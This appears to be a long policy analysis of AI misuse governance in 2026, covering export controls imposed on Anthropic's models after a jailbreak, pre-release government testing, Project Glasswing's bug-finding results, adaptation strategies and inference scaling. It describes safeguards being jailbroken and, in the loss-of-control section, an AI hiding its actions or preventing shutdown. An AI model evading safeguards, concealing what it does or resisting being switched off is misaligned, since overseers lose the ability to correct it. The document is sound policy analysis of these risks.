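The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's evidence concerned what the jailbreak had produced. An official could accept all of it and still worry about what else might get through, since outsiders had taken no more than three days to find a gap in the safeguards on an exceptionally capable hacking model. Anthropic's testing is the best public evidence that the gap was narrow, but Anthropic wanted to keep selling the model. The government's own evaluation would be the natural check on that testing, but Kessler gave the committee few details about it.

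### What changed before access returned

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again, exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had done to get the exemption. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed off, presumably because it was meant for the public.

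Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. Lutnick wrote in his letter that he was lifting the controls because Anthropic had promised the government it would look for security risks and address them, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

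Anthropic went further in its own announcement. It offered designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test those models, and computing power for government research.

The promises probably mattered at least as much as the new classifier. Anthropic says government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, a fix for one technique is unlikely to explain the whole change of mind. Neither side suggests that Anthropic retrained the underlying model, and Anthropic described changes only to the safeguards around the model and to its own relationship with the government.

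Access ended within hours because the weights had stayed under the company's control. If Anthropic had published them on 9 June, the same letter could have stopped further downloads from its own site but not the use of copies people already had. The episode is strong evidence that a developer can withdraw a closed model quickly, but weaker evidence that withdrawal prevents harm, since nobody has shown that an attack was under way or would have followed.

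The developer was also willing to obey, and the order came only three days after launch. Withdrawal could not take back answers users had already received, and it would have done nothing about a stolen copy. The government wanted to exclude only foreigners, but the company had to exclude everyone because it had never built the identity checks that a narrower order would need.

### Whether using a model is an export

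American export controls cover technical information as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, immediately and without public consultation. It had often used these "is-informed" letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

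The legal dispute is whether a person who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export is a considerable stretch. A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the department took the view that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law if the provider transferred no technology or source code.

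Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have had little purpose if the department already had that power.

One possible reply from the department is that a foreign company could use its access to distil Fable 5, so selling access gives away part of the technology. The law review essay argues that this probably wouldn't persuade a court, because the same rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

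A second reply is that export law may cover the models' answers. The law counts information needed to develop or use a controlled item as technology, so Rozenshtein thinks it arguably covers an answer that would help someone build software for a cyberattack. This is closer to what worried the government. But the letter restricted all foreign access to both models, not just access to dangerous answers, so the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

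The letter's legal grounds were a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the concern about military-intelligence users some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person regardless of country.

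Export law would fit model weights better than use, since weights are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, because Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. In May 2025 the Trump administration had also announced that it would rescind the Biden-era rule that briefly put model weights on the export control list.

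No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down but dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore send another letter on the same disputed authority. The next company would probably also comply before contesting the order, because breaking export law is a much bigger risk than losing a few weeks of sales.

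### Testing models before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a more cooperative process. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

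The order also bars using its testing section to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. That limit applies only to the section itself, so the Commerce Department could still require a licence under export law, and did so ten days later.

OpenAI went through an improvised version of the new process before officials had finished designing it. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to approved partners at first. The government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default. teiss reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The general release followed in July.

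Officials showed the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the meetings, who said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because a test of an early version may miss later improvements and provides little evidence about the final safeguards.

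The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. The executive order had made no such distinction. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same meeting they were considering whether to add open-weight models. Chinese models such as Kimi K3 are a separate problem, because their developers have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme.

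This exclusion leaves out the models that most need testing before release. If officials miss a danger in a closed model, the developer can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did. The review before an open-weight model's release is the last chance to keep its weights from spreading. The administration may have judged that the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, so testing those would give enough warning. That warning would help defenders prepare, but it would not stop an open-weight developer from releasing a model with the same abilities later.

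The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. In 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says she thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Kessler told lawmakers in July that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

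By mid-October the White House had still not released the text. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies in the scheme could share their models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

### When the weights are public

None of these controls affects a copy of the weights that someone else is running, which is the usual objection to relying on them. A related weakness is that a developer can't withdraw an ability that other companies' models also have. In defending Fable 5, Anthropic reported that several less capable models found the same software flaws when it tested them on the material in Amazon's report. One was Kimi K2.7, an older model from Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If Anthropic is right,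 an attacker who wanted only those abilities lost nothing when Fable 5 went offline.

Supporters can reply that the controls are meant for abilities that only a few closed models have. Mythos 5 is a good example, if Anthropic is right that no other model is as good at exploiting software. Keeping it from criminals is useful until they get a substitute, so the reply is stronger the longer that takes. Developers should also keep reviewing their safeguards, because once anyone can download a model with the same ability, blocking it annoys lawful users without protecting anyone.

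### Power over lawful users

Controls on use give companies and governments power over people who have done nothing wrong. The June order took Fable 5 away from its lawful users for almost three weeks, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained publicly that the ban was hampering defensive work, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

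Officials might also use the power selectively. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company sought limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's earlier decision. None of this proves that the security concern was a pretext, but the public had no way to find out because the government acted through a private letter with no published standard.

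A secret testing framework raises a milder version of the same problem. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune (2026) that they feared it would entrench closed models with a kind of government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. The largest companies had seen rules that many of their competitors had not.

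Supporters of use controls mostly answer that the power needs a proper legal basis. A statute could set out what evidence justifies a withdrawal, who reviews it and how quickly a company can appeal. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks by how much more they let a user do than existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. The companies have an obvious interest in low scores, so the system would be more credible if outside testers did the scoring.

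Developers would still control access if the government were left out. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), before June Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which organisations could use their most capable security models, and often included large business customers. A hospital that is left out has no more right to appeal a company's decision than an official's. Whoever decides, it would help to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners and to give small defenders who aren't already the developer's customers a way to get access.

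### Whether the controls drive users away

Strict controls may push people towards open-weight models, where no developer can monitor users or cut them off. A business that lost its main AI system overnight in June has a good reason to want a model it can run itself. False alarms and data retention also make open-weight models more attractive, especially to security researchers, whose ordinary work classifiers can mistake for misuse. It is unclear how many customers switched after the June shutdown.

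Cost will keep many users from running an open-weight model themselves. Renting the chips for a model like Kimi K3 would cost about $1.1 million a year, which only a business with heavy use could justify. Smaller customers would more likely buy access from a company that hosts open-weight models, and that company could run some checks of its own. Users willing to accept an older closed model could also use Opus 4.8 throughout June, since the order did not affect it.

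The effect of controls also depends on which users they drive away. The controls have partly worked if a criminal switches from Fable 5 to a weaker open-weight model. But if a hospital's security team switches, it has a worse tool to defend itself with, and the developer loses a customer whose requests helped it learn what legitimate security work looks like. Developers can lose fewer defenders by vetting them and giving them a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. That only helps defenders who can pass the vetting, and small organisations with no security staff are the least likely to apply.

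## The case for using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind strict controls on dangerous models. In 2025, she agreed that AI could soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some terrorist groups would try, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she rejects the usual conclusion that governments must keep such models from spreading at all. She thinks this policy, known as nonproliferation, would become less effective every year while restricting more and more people.

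### Why the controls would have to keep growing

Her argument depends on how quickly the cost of matching an existing AI capability falls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

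Grok 4's training run cost $490 million. If the cost of matching the model fell at the same rate, it would be $49 million after two years and about $5 million after four. Very few organisations can spend $490 million on a single model, but thousands can spend $5 million. A government trying to withhold the capability would have to watch all of them, as well as everyone who downloads an open-weight model with the same ability.

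Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a small nuclear bomb needs less uranium, and less enriched uranium, every year. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and still miss more. Real bombs still need a lot of enriched uranium, which has kept nuclear controls at least partly workable. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Kyle Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, notes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes arms control easier.

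Toner thinks a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The abilities of a model as big as Kimi K3, which needs at least ten specialised chips, may take longer to reach a laptop. But the argument holds even if they take five years, because the controls would still have to become stricter to stay as effective.

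Toner thinks that securing chips and weights and adding safeguards could each have a place in a broader strategy. She objects to using them to block a capability's spread indefinitely, which is what she takes Hendrycks and colleagues to be proposing. But they also describe their controls as a way to gain time to build resilience, so the disagreement may be narrower than it looks. Toner has found in conversation that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of a year or two in open releases, which is close to her own position.

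### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes instead treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can build defences against it. For cyberattacks, she suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threats, building new models' abilities into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and investing in vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

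The buffer runs from when defenders can clearly see a capability coming to when it is widely available. One way to lengthen it is to postpone wide availability. AI companies already do this to some extent by keeping their best models closed, since open-weight equivalents arrive months or years later. Toner supports limited measures of this kind, even if people want to call them nonproliferation.

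The other way is to predict the capability earlier. For example, AI companies run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps towards making a biological weapon. OpenAI reported in the safety documentation for its Deep Research system that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered that forecast clear enough to say that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

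Forecasts have an advantage over delay because they restrict nobody. But they are useful only if someone acts on them, and an official who spends a large budget on a threat that arrives late or never will find it harder to get funding the next time.

### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

Bernardi and colleagues offer a method for choosing which defences to build. They trace harm through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. Controls on training and access act on the first two steps. Adaptation is whatever society can do about the last three, assuming the capability exists and has spread.

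Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients) and sends them to staff at an arms manufacturer. Someone falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's systems and sells its weapon designs to a hostile state.

The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' names and contact details off the internet, and governments can make punishment more likely. Bernardi and colleagues call these measures avoidance. Defence means making the attempt fail. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails, install software that flags them, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval each time. Remedy means limiting the harm if the criminal succeeds anyway. The company might have left false designs among the real ones, and governments could discourage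 its experienced engineers from going to work for the buyer, because designs are often hard to use without unwritten know-how.

The three kinds of measure act on different parts of the same product:

expected harm = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If AI let criminals send ten times as many equally convincing emails, the expected harm would rise tenfold. Measures that halved each of the three factors would bring it back down to 1.25 times the original level, without anyone restricting the model. These numbers are invented, but several mediocre defences can together reduce harm substantially as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

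Most of these defences would also work against a criminal who writes the emails by hand. Their main drawback is that the potential victims, including arms manufacturers, hospitals and taxpayers, have to pay for them. A limit on what AI companies may release puts more of the cost on the companies.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure whether they work. They admit that this cycle can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

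### Resilience and extraordinary interventions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy from a different view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. They proposed resilience as one of the main defences against the misuse of AI.

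Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. They judge how extraordinary a government intervention is by three features: whether it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An intervention with more of these features is more extraordinary and needs a stronger justification.

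The June order against Fable 5, issued after Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, had all three. The Commerce Department acted on a danger that no known attack had confirmed, cut off every lawful user, and gave the order in a private letter. A voluntary review before release ranks much lower on the scale, and Kapoor and Narayanan think one could help by giving defenders more time.

Their main practical objection to nonproliferation is that it relies on a single chokepoint. A much cheaper training method could defeat it all at once, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences. Resilience spreads the defences across many organisations, so no single failure would undo them all.

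They also argue that society has absorbed similar shocks before. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Anyone can download automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers from these tools because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

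The comparison with older tools only partly supports their case. Many of those tools feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, and a skilled person then has to work out whether an attacker could use the crash. Claude Mythos Preview, the early version of Mythos that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, could do that part as well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model built a working attack that would let a criminal set up a convincing fake of a bank's website by exploiting wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. Attackers using older tools were still limited by a shortage of expertise, which models like this reduce.

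In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks today. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want alignment to be only one part of a broad set of defences. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI improves, delaying its effects on society.

That slowness is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's position on misuse. A hospital has to find money, test the software and retrain its staff before it is better protected, while an attacker, as they acknowledge, can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. They also concede that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government is not known for providing. It is much easier to issue an executive order against one company. The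 case for resilience is therefore stronger as a recommendation to governments than as a forecast of what they will do.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release generally, so it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

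Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Small hospitals and local water companies could benefit when a partner fixed software they used, but most could not use the model themselves.

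#### What the partners found

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's result is some of the best evidence for the project because it includes fixes as well as discoveries.

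Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from its scans of open-source software up to October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these had high or critical ratings. The company based the count on a survey of only some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times greater. Outsiders can't check this, because firms such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix their own software without announcing the source of each discovery.

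The security expert Bruce Schneier, a sceptic from early on, denied in June that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The tests Anthropic cites suggest that Mythos is more capable than other models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. But a model can be best at the hardest tasks and have little advantage on easier ones, and Anthropic itself says that many publicly available models already find large numbers of flaws.

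#### What they fixed

The fixes are easier to see in open-source software, because the code is public and Anthropic publishes a record of its reports. In November, *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared that record with criticism from the security company VulnCheck.

| Flaws in open-source software, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
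| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or less than 2% of everything the models had found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, counting only reports that Anthropic's ledger marks as closed. Cornelißen explains that the higher count also includes flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report. The higher count is the better measure of security because a fix protects users whether or not the maintainer replies.

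The models' false alarms explain some of the gap. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid, but they had checked only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic's definition of valid also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix.

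Most of the delay comes from the human work between a discovery and a fix. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, and write a report. Then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to write and test the patch. Anthropic reported in May that high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

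Companies fix flaws in their own code faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to do the work and can assign more staff to it. Customers using Claude Security, a product built on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

VulnCheck also says that, as far as it knows, attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, which it takes as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. However, a successful head start would also produce a low number, because defenders would have fixed the flaws before attackers found them. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so both have a financial interest in the question.

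#### How long the head start lasted

Defenders had the most capable hacking model to themselves for about nine weeks, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and that some might release them without safeguards. Defenders had no head start on flaws that weaker public models could already find.

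Anthropic has since begun to act as if the remaining time is short. From 2027 it will give maintainers 30 days, down from 90, to fix serious flaws before it makes them public, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Other flaws will have a 45-day limit (Anthropic, 2026, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*). VulnCheck counted two duplicate findings in Anthropic's record in September and more than 1,600 in November. The rise fits this explanation, although better record-keeping could also account for some of it.

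A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to work faster but does not give them more people. If they cannot keep up, attackers may learn about some flaws before a patch exists.

### Whether there is enough time

Project Glasswing gives a rough idea of how much time patching needs. Maintainers fixed 629 flaws in about seven months, or 90 a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 reported to them would take more than four years. The backlog is probably less serious than that suggests, because many of the reports are recent and some describe flaws that don't matter. But it would have to be several times smaller to be cleared within a one-year buffer, and the estimate leaves out tens of thousands of findings that nobody has reported yet.

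Once a patch is written, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it, and meanwhile attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The wolfSSL flaw now has a patch, but the library runs on billions of devices, and some of their owners will never update them. Those owners can end up worse off than if the flaw had not been discovered.

To prepare for a biological attack, governments can buy masks, improve ventilation and monitor sewage before anyone knows which pathogen to expect, so they could have started years ago. But scientists can't develop a vaccine against a new pathogen until they have identified it. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally quick, and producing enough for everyone took longer. If the gap between closed and open-weight models is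 only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, it is too short to build a vaccine factory, but it might be long enough to extend a screening rule to more DNA suppliers.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. AI might advance so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about how society would fare in that case. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because the weights would have spread before anyone knew what the models could do.

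Time may not be enough either if an attack is easier to carry out than to stop. Suppose 99% of 10,000 hospitals install a patch. Attackers can search automatically for the other 100, so the patch protects most patients but does not prevent every attack. Backup systems and practised emergency plans could still keep the damage small. A contagious pathogen is a harder case, because a government that stops 99 out of 100 releases may still face a pandemic from the one it misses. The case for adaptation is therefore strongest for harms roughly proportional to the number of successful attacks. There is a much stronger argument for also delaying the spread of a capability if a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

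### Newer models against older ones

Some people think defenders can stay safe as long as they have better models than attackers. A company might use this year's model to find flaws that attackers could exploit with last year's, or scientists might use a newer model to design vaccines against viruses made with an older one. On this view, governments should concentrate on keeping the most advanced models in responsible hands.

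Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases as one way to use the adaptation buffer, but she doesn't think it justifies a general policy of nonproliferation. Bernardi and colleagues say that for it to succeed in cybersecurity, frontier models have to find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them.

Glasswing suggests that finding flaws is now the easy part. Anthropic said in November that its newest version, Mythos 5.2, was even better at finding them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). That helps little if maintainers already have thousands of reports waiting. Newer models can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use them for this. But The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems, so somebody still has to check them.

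The advantage should be larger for software that developers have not released yet. They can have the best available model find and remove flaws in new code before any attacker sees it, and users don't have to install a fix later. Most of the danger comes from older systems. A newer model can't replace a power station control computer that its manufacturer stopped supporting ten years ago, although it may help the operator isolate the computer from the internet.

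Defenders also have to be able to use the newer model. In October, Anthropic widened access for security professionals who pass its checks and divided it into three tiers. The lowest is for defensive work such as responding to incidents, the middle is for people with permission to attack systems in order to test them, and the highest is for a small group authorised to test the safety systems themselves. In Anthropic's test of 50 cyberattack tasks, the safeguards on the lowest tier blocked 46. Those on the middle tier blocked none, and the model completed 34. The tiers let Anthropic give the model to more defenders with less risk of helping an attacker who passes the checks. But Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about organisations such as schools, small hospitals and local government offices, which often have no security team to apply. They call Glasswing important but insufficient on its own.

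### Loss of control

Toner limits the argument to misuse by people. She says societies have often adapted to technologies that gave criminals and terrorists new powers, but they have no experience with machines that are smarter and more capable than humans. She is much less confident that adaptation would help with such machines. Her argument also doesn't cover policies aimed at the frontier. Among those, she sees promise in chip export controls and in chip features that could help the US and China verify an agreement.

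Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual kind of loss of control, in which companies and governments hand more and more important decisions to AI because it seems to make them better or more cheaply. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes fields until the systems had proved reliable, require a human to approve certain decisions, and remove an AI system from a role in which it did harm. Each of these measures needs people who can still recognise a bad decision and have the power to reverse it. People would lose that ability if a system could hide what it was doing or stop them from switching it off. More time to prepare would help only if researchers used it to learn how to prevent this.

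## The case that running costs will become the real limit

Someone who steals or downloads a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. Ord argues that a copy of the weights will be worth less if developers get most of their future gains from inference scaling, which means using more compute each time a model is used.

Ord first made the argument in an essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), and repeated it more cautiously that October in a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He wrote in the essay that inference scaling could "derail" the use of training-compute thresholds, but in the report that it complicates them and only "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights.

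In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compared training to an employee's education and inference to the time the employee spends on a job. A company that wants a better report can hire someone with more schooling, allow ten hours for the work instead of one, or give the same brief to ten employees and choose the best result. AI developers do the equivalent of the last two when they let a model reason for longer or run many attempts in parallel. Training is a one-time expense, but longer reasoning and extra attempts add to the cost of every job.

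### What a copy saves its holder

If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the chips from a training run might support 1,160 copies instead of 116,000, and 64 rented chips would support 6 copies of Kimi K3 instead of 600.

Suppose a group steals a model that cost $490 million to train, and spends $50 million a year running it. In the first year, the theft saves the group about 91% of what it would have paid to train and run the model itself. If every task needs 100 times as much compute, the annual running cost rises to $5 billion and the first-year saving falls to about 9%. The group still avoids the $490 million training cost, but it needs about ten times that much each year to run the model on the same scale.

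Running costs would also limit the use of open-weight models, which Ord described to 80,000 Hours as becoming "bring your own compute". Ordinary users would gain less from a free download, and governments would have less reason to fear it, because the model would still be expensive to run.

The argument is strongest if training stops improving the weights. Ord wrote amid reports that training models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, perhaps because developers were running out of good text. In his main scenario, training stays at roughly the level of GPT-5 while inference grows a hundredfold. Developers have kept increasing their spending on training since then. If training and inference both keep improving performance, thieves will need more chips, but the weights will also be more worth stealing.

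### When the extra compute goes back into the weights

Developers can also use inference scaling during training. They spend heavily to get unusually good answers from the current model, then train a new model to produce similar answers directly. They pay for this once, however many people use the new model, and anyone who copies its file gets the benefit without the expense.

Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It had a neural network that judged positions without looking ahead, and a search procedure that ran the network thousands of times before choosing a move. The program played 25,000 games against itself using the search. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, which gave the next round of searching a better starting point. Ord calls the search step amplification and the training step distillation,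 and AlphaGo Zero repeated them more than a thousand times.

After 40 days of training, the program had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network still scored 3,055, which is professional level. The weights alone held a great deal of skill that had once required expensive searching. But most of the program's lead over humans depended on searching during the game, so someone who copied the weights and couldn't afford the search would have had a much weaker player.

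It is unclear how far this would work for language models. A Go program learns from a definite win or loss, and few kinds of work have such a clear result. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the exact method had perhaps a 10% chance of working, though he thought something similar had a substantial chance. If such a method worked, companies could also improve their internal models a great deal without outsiders noticing, so Ord wants them to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

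### How a small model could match a large one

Inference scaling causes a different problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. The example follows from a rule of thumb in the Forethought essay, which counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

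effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

A factor of 10,000 is four orders of magnitude, so the sum is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or nearly 10^27. The 0.7 is uncertain. Ord cites estimates that ten times as much inference is worth between three and ten times as much training, which would put the result from 10^26 to 10^28.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. With enough inference, the resulting model might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the American thresholds, even though its weights have not changed. The thresholds were meant to identify what Forethought calls "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects".

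Adding inference to the legal total would not solve this, because even a single use that takes a great deal of compute is small next to a training run. If a user multiplied the tokens used for an answer by a million, from 10,000 to 10 billion, that would add only about 0.02% to the compute of a training run on 15 trillion tokens.

#### How far inference can stretch

With current methods, performance often reaches a plateau, after which more inference brings no improvement. Ord treats this as the main limit on the 10^27 example, but expects companies to keep increasing the amount of inference a model can use before it plateaus. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Because these are two different models, the comparison does not show one model improving across the whole range.

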